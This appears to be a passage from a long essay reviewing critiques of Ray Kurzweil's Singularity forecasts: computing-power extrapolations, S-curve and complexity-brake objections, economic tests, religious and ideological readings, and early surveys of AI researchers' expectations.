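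The fourth step also requires very fast growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, and Kurzweil allowed about thirteen years for them, or one every five months. He also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰, for specialised chips and computers borrowed over the internet. Starting there still requires a doubling every eight months. In 2005 he put the actual rate at one a year. At that rate, the billionfold margin arrives in the early 2060s from the lower figure or the early 2050s from the higher one, so the 2045 date depends on the doublings speeding up.

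### Software from the brain

Kurzweil still expected to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that researchers were turning the data into working models soon after collecting it. His favourite example was Lloyd Watts's program for hearing, which copied five parallel pathways in the auditory system and could locate and identify sounds. The scanners of 2005 could not make out single neurons in a living brain, but Kurzweil expected the robots in the bloodstream to do so in the 2020s.

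Kurzweil thought that researchers could ignore most of the brain's detail. He estimated that simulating every quirk of every connection would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second, but that reproducing what each region does would take only a thousandth of that. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, but the genome encodes only its basic wiring pattern, which is repeated billions of times.

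The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing data with insight. Data about the brain might be growing exponentially, but understanding was growing slowly and steadily, much as cheap DNA sequencing had not made genetics easy. AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil argued understanding would grow fast but never estimated how much of it a human-level machine needed, so his argument does not establish the date of 2029. Linden has been right about the pace. Neuroscientists did not publish the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain until 2024, and that brain has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has some 86 billion.

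### The countdown and the S-curves

Kurzweil also charted events from the origin of life to the personal computer, with the time since each event on the horizontal axis and the wait until the next one on the vertical axis. On logarithmic scales the events fell close to a straight line, which seemed to show that the gaps between them were shrinking towards the present. Readers suspected him of choosing events to fit the line, so in the book he plotted fifteen lists that other people had compiled, including Carl Sagan's, and the events still fell close to a straight line.

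Pooling lists removes one person's bias but keeps any bias all the compilers share. People know recent history in more detail, so they list the transistor and the internet separately but treat a hundred thousand years of stone tools as one event. Kevin Kelly, who had spoken at the Stanford symposium, added that the Singularity would look near from any point on such a curve. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that his metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity. This clarifies the metaphor, but the countdown chart is still poor evidence. The 2045 date does not depend on the chart, because Kurzweil calculated it from computing power.

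One of the fifteen lists came from Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Modis had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same sort of data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, in which the rate depends on both how much has already grown and how much room remains. Such a curve looks exponential at first. By his figures, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent too high when growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, but is twice as high as the S-curve at the halfway point.

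Modis's best example is American oil. An exponential fits total production very well from 1859 to 1951 and then increasingly badly. From oil, transistors and world population, he concluded that a trend can grow at most about fourteenfold after it starts to have a serious effect on society. Fisher and Severini give a similar example from the historian Henry Adams, who derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output and extended it to human thought. In 1909 Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

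Kurzweil replied, as he had in 2001, that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. He now also calculated the final ceiling, based on work by the physicist Seth Lloyd. A kilogram of matter could in principle perform 10⁴² calculations a second without overheating, far more than the Singularity needs. Modis answered that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. In *there will be no singularity extended* (2011), he added that growth slows between one curve and the next.

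Both men accepted that growth must eventually stop but disagreed about where, and the ceilings Modis predicted have proved too low. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow by at most another factor of eight. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion, and Nvidia's main AI chip of 2024 has 104 billion on each of its two halves. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent within ten years, though he allowed for more growth much later. About two-thirds of the world's people were online by 2024.

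But Kurzweil's curve was too steep. According to David Honigmann, who reviewed the book's 2024 sequel for *The Spectator*, a dollar bought about 12 million computations a second in 2005 and about 48 billion in 2024, which is twelve doublings, or one every nineteen months. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the book's twentieth anniversary, puts computing per dollar in 2023 about a hundred times below Kurzweil's forecast.

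Modis also tried to measure change by defining a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the wait that follows, so a milestone followed by a ten-year wait adds five times as much as one followed by fifty years. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis fitted an S-curve to 27 milestones and found that the world was 50.1 per cent of the way to the curve's ceiling in 1990, a figure more precise than a list of events chosen by judgement can support.

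The method predicts when milestones should occur. An exponential trend would have produced them in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* Modis saw none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033, and he suggested it might involve AI. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he accepted AI as a milestone but dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He refitted the curve and now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. Modis says an exponential fits everything before the Renaissance as well as his S-curve does, so the bend in his curve depends on a handful of recent events. He also has no measured points beyond the peak.

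### The complexity brake

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who shared many of Kurzweil's values, complained in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil saw exponential curves everywhere, from brain imaging to mobile phones. "The Singularity Isn't Near", which Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, was the most influential version of this complaint. Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had funded an institute to map the brain, and Greaves was a computer scientist who worked for him.

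Allen and Greaves made roughly this argument:

1. Faster hardware is not enough. Human-level AI also needs software of a kind that nobody knows how to write.
2. Writing it requires a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".
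4. Understanding of the brain will therefore not grow exponentially, however fast computers become.

Allen and Greaves thought AI programs showed the same problem. A program could be superb at chess and useless at anything else, and researchers had not found a way to give machines the flexibility of a child. They argued that evolution had shaped each circuit of the brain for its own job, so scientists could not work out one circuit and apply the answer to the rest. They expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the Singularity was near.

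Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. Allen and Greaves had written that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law. He compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behaviour of a gas even though nobody can predict the motion of a single molecule. The comparison shows that a reliable trend can come from unpredictable parts, but nobody has derived Kurzweil's law from the behaviour of engineers the way physicists can derive the gas laws from the motion of molecules.

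Kurzweil had a better answer on software. He cited a report to President Obama that described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and programs of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, an improvement of some 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This refutes the idea that software hardly improves. But it is only one problem, and people already knew how to solve it slowly, which was not true of human-level AI.

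He also mentioned Watson, the IBM program that had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. Watson had extracted its general knowledge from about 200 million pages of text, rather than having programmers type it in.

The exchange about the brain repeated a quarrel from the year before. Kurzweil often pointed out that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but is so repetitive that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million, less than the program for Microsoft Word. He argued that the brain's initial design must fit into part of this, so it could not be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed.

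In August 2010 the biologist PZ Myers had attacked this argument in a blog post called "Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain". He pointed out that genes specify proteins and help control when cells make them, but the brain's wiring emerges over years as billions of cells respond to one another and to the outside world, so nobody can work it out from the genome sequence alone. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed doing so. He expected researchers to learn the brain's design by studying brains, and used the genome only to show that the design was of manageable size.

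Kurzweil's narrower claim is sound, but a short description may leave out much of what it relies on. A soufflé recipe can be three lines long if the cook already knows how to fold in egg whites. The genome likewise relies on the machinery of the cell and the chemistry of proteins. Even a design that really is short may take a very long time to find.

Large trained models have settled part of this dispute in a way neither side expected. With standard software libraries, a programmer can write a basic program for training a language model in under a thousand lines, while the trained model may fill hundreds of gigabytes. So a compact design can grow into something enormously complicated by learning, as Kurzweil said. But the program depends on those libraries much as a genome depends on the cell, as Myers might have pointed out.

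The models count most against the second step of Allen and Greaves's argument, which held that developers would need to understand human cognition before they could build AI. Developers built systems that converse, write software and prove theorems without first working out how people do these things, and they still only partly understand how the systems work. The complaint that AI programs are narrow has held up just as poorly. Kurzweil shared the mistaken premise, however, because his main route to AI also depended on understanding the brain.

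The brake is real. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Their estimate quantifies Hanson's earlier objection to Vinge. Moore's law lasted as long as it did because companies kept hiring more researchers.

### Walsh's six arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years, close to Kurzweil's date, but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. His paper is therefore a reply to Good and Vinge more than to Kurzweil, whose date comes from projections of computing power.

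Walsh's first argument adapts Vinge's remark that a dog would have no human insights however fast it thought. Walsh quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written that processing power "is not a pixie dust". Kurzweil agreed that speed was not enough, so he and Walsh differed mainly over how hard it would be to find what else was needed. Later language models partly support both views, because they needed vastly more computing power as well as a good learning method and most of the text on the internet.

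Walsh's second argument is that nobody has shown why human intelligence should be the tipping point. Kurzweil's reason was that machines can copy their skills to one another. That is a real advantage, but machines have had it at every level of ability. They have also passed people in different skills at different times, so there may be no single day when they reach "the human level".

Walsh's third argument, which he thought one of the strongest, was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He pointed out that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but that human researchers, not speech recognisers, had done all the work of improving deep learning. Similarly, people find it easier to learn French than to become better at learning.

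This was a fair description of 2016. But Good's argument only requires a machine that is skilled at designing machines. AI systems now write code for training their successors and run some of the experiments. When the task is AI research, there is little distinction between doing the task and improving the system that does it.

The argument from diminishing returns has held up much better. Walsh noted that if improvements keep shrinking, their total may be limited, which is also the weak point of Good's explosion. AI systems had tended to improve quickly at first and then stall, and the problems might also get harder faster than the machines got better. Large models improved for years without stalling, but their errors fall by a roughly constant fraction each time developers multiply the computing power by ten, and each tenfold increase adds more computing power than all the previous ones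 together. Kurzweil relied on cheaper hardware and rising budgets to supply it, and so far they have. The main open question about an intelligence explosion is still whether AI systems that do research can find improvements faster than the improvements become scarce.

Walsh's last two arguments are that physics or the nature of complex systems may limit intelligence, and that some problems get harder so fast as they grow that even exponential progress cannot keep up. A salesman who checks every order of visiting twenty cities has to compare about 10¹⁸ routes, and each extra city multiplies that number. Walsh conceded that AI mostly handles such problems with shortcuts that find good, if not perfect, answers. These limits also apply to people, and they do not show how far above human intelligence the ceiling is.

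### Two economists

If the Singularity were on its way, its effects ought to be visible in the economy. In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) noted that Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather. He thought progress outside computing and communications had become very slow, and he enjoyed the blogger Daniel Davies's verdict that "any sufficiently advanced punditry is indistinguishable from bollocks". But he took Moore's law seriously and asked what would happen to the economy if computing kept getting cheaper.

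The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. Suppose the price of computing halves:

| Computing that people then buy | Elasticity | Spending on computing | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than twice as much | Below 1 | Falls | Computing becomes almost free and stops adding to growth |
| Twice as much | 1 | Unchanged | Growth continues at about 3 per cent a year |
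| More than twice as much | Above 1 | Rises | Computing takes over the economy, which grows ever faster |

Quiggin called the middle row a "knife-edge", because ordinary growth continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one. In communications, he wrote, technical progress had jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent when the industry went digital around 1990. A few years of such progress across the whole economy would make most economic forecasts worthless, even if it fell short of Kurzweil's Singularity. He guessed the elasticity was slightly above one. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near but, unlike most critics, would not rule out an unprecedented boom.

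William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, tested similar ideas in a 2015 paper, "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" On the demand side, he asked whether people were spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest. Mostly they were not. On the supply side, he asked whether computers and software were replacing labour so easily that growth would become self-reinforcing. If so, the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, computers and software should make up a rising share of capital, and growth in productivity and wages should accelerate.

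The two shares were rising, but productivity and wages were not accelerating, and most of his other tests failed too. When he extended the trends that did point towards a singularity, they reached it no earlier than about 2100. He reached the same conclusion in the version a journal published in 2021.

Later productivity figures do not support Kurzweil much. *Halfway to the Singularity* puts the rise in American productivity at 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004 and only 18 per cent between 2005 and 2019. Kurzweil usually replies that economic statistics miss most of the benefit of technology, because they record a phone at its retail price although its computing power would once have cost a fortune. He is right that people get a lot for nothing, but hardly anyone would have paid the old price, so it greatly overstates what the phone is worth.

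A better objection to Nordhaus is that his tests measure only past trends. If Moravec's equations were right, an economist who ran these tests seven years before the singularity would find nothing unusual. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in 2015, but much weaker evidence about 2045. Language models do not refute his results, because the models came later and because a technology can be impressive for years before it changes national statistics.

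Quiggin had reposted his review in 2012 and seen little need to change it. In October 2026, while reading a debate about AI and economic growth, he realised that he had already sketched the analysis, and he used AI as a search tool to find it. He republished it as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with a subtitle saying that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. The joke fits the field's early promises better than it fits Kurzweil, who has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999.

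He reposted the review on 29 November, with a new introduction, as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). The price of running AI models is falling steeply and use is growing fast, so the elasticity now matters to anyone who has invested in a data centre. If superintelligent agents arrive, he wrote, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone. Society would still gain a great deal, but most of the money spent on data centres would be lost. Quiggin found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", citing signs that spending on AI use was levelling off, but said nobody could be sure.

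## The forecasts read as religion and ideology

Modis, Allen and the economists asked whether Kurzweil's curves would continue. Other critics thought the story he and Moravec attached to the curves sounded like prophecy. In that story, a great change is near, people who live to see it need never die, and the dead may return.

### Lanier's six beliefs

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, musician and pioneer of virtual reality, wrote about this as an insider. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, described six beliefs that he thought many of his friends and colleagues held, and called them "cybernetic totalism":

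1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience is unreal or unimportant.
4. Something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of computer systems as well as their speed.
6. Computers will soon overwhelm people and take control of matter and life, perhaps around 2020.

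Only the last two are forecasts. Lanier called the sixth an "eschatological cataclysm", after eschatology, the branch of theology about the end of the world. He thought it followed from the other five and shared a doctrine of "historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies.

His main objection, however, was about engineering. Nobody knew how to write the software that would start the process, so believers expected it to evolve by itself. Lanier doubted that it would, because software was getting slower and more bloated as hardware improved. His laptop had needed about an hour to index its files ten years earlier, but his new, far faster one had to run overnight, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks". He also argued that whatever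 changes quickly cannot change very much. Germs soon evolve resistance to a drug, but would take a very long time to become owls.

In this part of the essay, Lanier rejected the idea that a neural network might become capable by growing large and fast enough, but developers have since built their most capable systems by training ever larger networks.

Lanier's point about the Turing test has held up better. He argued that a machine may pass either because it has become smarter or because people have become less so. His example was people who borrow money they don't need to improve a credit rating calculated by a simple program. He also warned that treating technology as if it acted on its own was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", because it let people avoid responsibility for what they built.

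Some of his targets partly agreed. Anders Sandberg admitted in *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, a reply to the Extropians' mailing list, that there was a lot of "badly thought out fluff" on the subject and that he had written some of it.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) rejected the label and corrected the date, explaining that he had predicted only the hardware for 2020 and the Singularity for perhaps 2040 or 2050. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to miss the longer trend. For example, he wrote that biochemists in 1985 who had just spent a year transcribing a ten-thousandth of the human genome could not believe that anyone would finish it in fifteen years.

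Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity was doubling every six years, while processors' value for money was doubling every year. Over thirty years, those rates would make programmers 32 times as productive and processors about a billion times better value. His own figures support Lanier's complaint about software and show why he relied so heavily on copying the brain.

Kurzweil called the coming changes "neither utopian nor dystopian" and denied that any particular story of the century was inevitable. This conceded little, because he still held that evolution would continue at its exponential pace, and his dates follow from that pace. Critics could easily find theology in his work, since he wrote that evolution is moving in "a spiritual direction": it leads to greater intelligence, beauty and love, qualities that people have described God as having to an infinite degree.

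### The rapture of the nerds

Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, the moment when Jesus will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), quoted in the SF Encyclopedia, calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Cory Doctorow credited MacLeod with the now usual form, "the rapture of the nerds", in a Locus column (2007), and he and Charles Stross used it as the title of a novel in 2012. But in the online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked the phrase up elsewhere, so MacLeod probably popularized it but didn't invent it.

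Several people who used the joke liked the idea of the Singularity. Doctorow said parts of the story excited him as much as they did its keenest promoters, and Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater". Robin Hanson, whose circle MacLeod was mocking, recommended the novel to the Extropians in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* (Hanson, 2000). He noted that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" and found it interesting to learn what their worst crimes were.

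The joke does capture how some believers lived. The technology magazine Red Herring (1999) described a couple who did not bother to exercise and planned to eat all the red meat they liked. They said they would be surprised if science had not made ageing irrelevant within 25 years, a period that ended in 2024.

The comparison with the Rapture fits less well with who would benefit, because the Rapture selects people by faith, while a machine that copied minds would work regardless of a person's beliefs. Andrew Orlowski, a journalist quoted in Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is the Singularity the Elite Geeks Version of the Rapture*, thought wealth would decide who benefited: "It is rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship."

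### Geraci's apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, made a full argument of the comparison in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, an article from the same year, compared Moravec's and Kurzweil's books with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. He found the same features in both:

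| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good and evil | Mind and body |
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
| Rescue, soon and certain | God will defeat evil, as he planned | Evolution will produce transcendent machines |
| A new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace |
| New bodies | Glorified and angelic | Robotic, then virtual |
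| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them so well that they live again |

Geraci thought that both men got their plot from Western culture, and that its familiar promises of salvation gave their books authority. He did not accuse either of secretly believing in God. He also noted exceptions such as Warwick, who expected people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

The first four rows of the comparison are weaker evidence than the last two. Any campaign to cure a disease also has an evil to defeat, a remedy on the way and a better world to follow, and nobody calls it apocalyptic. Moravec and Kurzweil also leave out Revelation's judgement, which separates the good from the wicked. But few technological forecasts promise new bodies and the return of the dead, and it is hard to explain these promises in Moravec and Kurzweil without mentioning religion.

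Geraci then looked for the books' influence. In a survey he advertised through a robotics website, 30 per cent of the robot enthusiasts who responded had read at least one of the books he called apocalyptic. They chose to take part, so the figure may not be typical even of hobbyists. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. He concluded that robotics research does not depend on promises of immortality, though many researchers knew of those promises.

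Geraci thinks the books win prestige and money. In his view, a roboticist who is preparing humanity's salvation has a stronger claim on everyone's attention, and perhaps on public funds, than one who builds a machine that can follow a corridor. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in December 2003, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with persuading Congress to double its spending on the field. Congress listened to Kurzweil, but that doesn't show that the promise of transcendence changed any votes. The government already had a national nanotechnology programme, and industry had ordinary commercial reasons to want more spending.

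His best example is Singularity University, a school that Kurzweil helped found at a NASA site in California with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. It used Kurzweil's books as textbooks, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate course.

Geraci used Japan to show that the Western story was not the only possible one. When industrial robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, which meant that they share in something that pervades everything, not that they would become conscious or replace anyone. Geraci thought such traditions helped the Japanese welcome robots into public life, but he admitted that scholars needed far more data.

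Others have drawn friendlier conclusions from the same resemblance. Cannon (2014), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, argued that Kurzweil's success shows that religion is evolving instead of dying out. Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, meant this as praise. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, traced the hope of transforming human life to both religious millennialism and the Enlightenment, whose thinkers wanted to use science to lengthen life and reason to remake society.

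### From religion to politics

The political criticism is nearly as old as the religious one. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, repeats an exchange between Moravec and the critic Mark Dery about people who would be left behind in the future. Dery said he would not compare failed strains of reptile with people at the bottom of society. Moravec replied, "But I would." The remark is hard to reconcile with his picture of comfortable human retirees, and it led critics to ask whose future he was describing.

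In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the most ambitious version of this criticism, "The TESCREAL bundle", in the journal *First Monday*. Mindplex's *TESCREALism* expands the acronym as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism is a movement to improve human reasoning, effective altruism is a movement to do good as effectively as possible, and longtermism is the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority.

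Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members, funders and a vision of utopia through artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost any intellectual task. They traced the vision to twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres thought that the eugenicists' habit of ranking people had survived in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement harmed marginalised groups and concentrated power.

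The history is real, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Gebru and Torres draw. Huxley's views are not evidence of what someone who wants to cure ageing in 2024 thinks about race or disability. The seven movements also include people with opposite aims, such as Yudkowsky, who campaigns to stop the machines that Kurzweil looks forward to. Gebru and Torres replied to this sort of objection that optimists and doomsayers both accept that AGI matters most. Their practical argument, which does not depend on the history, is that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything.

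Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, brought the argument to a wider audience in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He described an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one, suits businesses that depend on endless growth, and promises escape from all limits, including death. This helps explain why the ideology appeals to billionaires. Becker also argued that exponential trends always end. Unlike the explanation of the ideology's appeal, this argument bears directly on whether Kurzweil is right.

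Fisher and Severini examined the claim that AI is bound to bring a transformation, leaving aside whether AI will be good or bad. In 1983 Vinge was surer that the Singularity would happen than of how, and called the details "not important". Kurzweil called it humanity's destiny. More recently, Sam Altman of OpenAI has described AI progress as "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft avoids talk of destiny, but in Fisher and Severini's reading he treats technology as a force that nobody can resist. They accept that a transformation may be likely, but argue that to call it certain, one must be sure that machine intelligence is possible, that history will keep following its past patterns and that growth will remain exponential.

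They apply the same standard to the sceptics. Modis trusted S-curves the way Kurzweil trusted exponentials, and predicted that internet use in the United States would level off at around 72 per cent, but it has passed 90 per cent.

Fisher and Severini worry mainly that belief in the inevitability of AGI makes people race to build it. If governments and companies are convinced that somebody will build AGI, each has a reason to do it first. If AGI does become inevitable, their belief will be a large part of the cause. Competition is therefore the mechanism behind Lanier's self-fulfilling prophecy, and Vinge had already given it as the reason nobody could stop. But belief can only attract money and talent, not make an unworkable machine work. A race that succeeded would show that the forecasters were right about what was possible, even if they were wrong to say that people had no choice.

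### The replies

Supporters often answer that the comparison with religion is just an insult. Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* points out that a heart transplant is also astonishing, but is science and not a miracle. The underlying logic is sound, since a belief can have religious origins, or be comforting, and still be true. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* overlooks this when it argues that a science-fiction writer proposed the Singularity and that its supporters use the imagery of science fiction. Neither is evidence against it. The article's better argument was that sixty years of AI research pointed the other way, but that argument is weaker now that AI has improved so much.

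Defenders also point out that the forecasts carry dates and can fail. Most prophecies do not, but the American preacher William Miller told his followers to expect Christ's return by 1844. Some of them explained the failure away and founded a church that still exists. A date is useful only if the forecaster will accept the result, and Kurzweil has at least bet money on the Turing test. Some versions of the Singularity have no date. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* discusses one that defines it as a horizon beyond which people cannot predict, and which moves further off as they advance.

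The warnings fit the religious pattern least well. Joy wanted people to give up the technologies he feared, and Yudkowsky now expects superintelligence to kill believers and unbelievers alike. Apocalyptic religion also predicts doom, but it usually spares the faithful. Some people working to make AI safe may have cast themselves as saviours, as a critic might point out, but their character does not change how great the danger is.

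The religious reading is most useful for explaining claims that the calculations don't support. Kurzweil hopes to bring back his dead father, for example, but nothing in the price of computing implies that this will be possible. Religion explains much better than Moore's law why he writes about bringing back the dead, why he called a book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and why his work reached people who would never have read a book about processors. It may also explain the tendency Kevin Kelly noticed for people to expect utopia before they die.

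The religious reading is much less helpful with the dates, and some critics have been careless about them. Lanier placed Kurzweil's Singularity around 2020. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, found Kurzweil's speculations close to "the spiritual and religious" and placed the event around 2030, fifteen years before Kurzweil's own date. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, also offered a rival explanation for the recent progress in AI, which he attributed to researchers sharing data and code and competing on public problems. Evidence can count for or against that causal claim, whereas Geraci's comparison does not depend on whether computers kept improving after 1990.

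## How AI researchers answered as a profession, 1973 to 2023

Many of the roboticists Geraci met at Carnegie Mellon had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, so the famous forecasters may not have spoken for their field. Several people have polled AI researchers on what they expected. The first poll is more than fifty years old, and its results look cautious compared with what Simon and Minsky promised.

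### Michie's poll

Donald Michie had worked with Good at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and later ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh. In June 1972 he and nine other men met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their research. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) found that Michie gave them the same questionnaire about the future on the first and last days. Michie also put the questions to 67 British and American computer scientists and published their answers in *Nature* in February 1973.

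Michie asked how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) prints these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. The median answer was fifty years, which meant 2022. Michie also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of the respondents called it "negligible" and most of the rest called it "substantial".

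Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that the median forecast in Michie's survey was for a longer wait than the median in almost every later survey. Early AI researchers have a reputation for absurd optimism partly because the forecasts that survive are mostly public statements, which tend to be more hopeful than private opinions. Michie's median is imprecise, though, because he offered only five choices, and anyone who expected a wait of 35 years had to pick 20 or 50.

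At Lake Como the group listed dangers that sound familiar now: losing control of systems too complex to understand, computers as "aids for political megalomaniacs", and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". They then signed a conclusion that called for no action, saying the technology needed more time to develop. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". Powell thinks this was disingenuous because the group had just spent several days speculating, and attributes it partly to worries about funding. Michie knew by then that the Lighthill report would go against him. He tried and failed three times to reconvene the group.

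### The engineers' magazine

Grace knew of no other survey on human-level AI for the next three decades. In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the workshop that gave AI its name, and the organisers polled the audience. They asked for the earliest date by which machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said more than fifty years and 50 said never. Kurzweil had repeated his date of 2029 in a book the year before. But the wording sets a very high bar, and some who answered "never" may have been thinking of consciousness rather than ability.

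*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of an international engineering association, devoted a special report to the Singularity in June 2008. In its editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette asked why a mere journalist should doubt Kurzweil's claim that some people then alive would live indefinitely. "Because we all know it's wrong," he answered. He also gave better reasons, including that the promised date always fell conveniently within the believers' own lifetimes. He rejected the timetable and the promise of immortality but accepted that a machine would one day be conscious.

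Most of the scientists took the same view. In the special report, Rodney Brooks expected human-level machines to arrive gradually and strongly suspected that this would not happen before 2030. He set four tests: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought meeting them all might take ten years or a hundred. AI systems have since met the language test much more clearly than the dexterity test, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

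In 2008, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description of what is going on. They wrote that no program came close to passing. Many programs can now do this, but few people regard that as proof that they are conscious, so the test seems to have measured only an ability that was hard for programs at the time.

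The magazine also collected short opinions. Gordon Moore, whose law most of the forecasts relied on, called himself a sceptic and said he didn't know why. Hofstadter doubted that the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. Jeff Hawkins, who had founded a company to build machines modelled on the cortex, anticipated the present economics of AI better than anyone else in the issue. He thought machines might quickly become more intelligent than people but that there would be no runaway growth, because intelligence comes largely from experience and training, which use up resources.

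The editors' chart of who believed what carelessly labelled Bostrom a "true believer" who expected the Singularity within thirty years. Bostrom complained, pointing out that the same chart correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. The magazine returned to the question in 2017 under the title *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, which fairly summarized how little the experts agreed.

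### The panel at Asilomar

The field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gave a more formal answer. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and David Waltz. Waltz had made a hardware forecast like Moravec's. The participants met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, after months of email and telephone calls.

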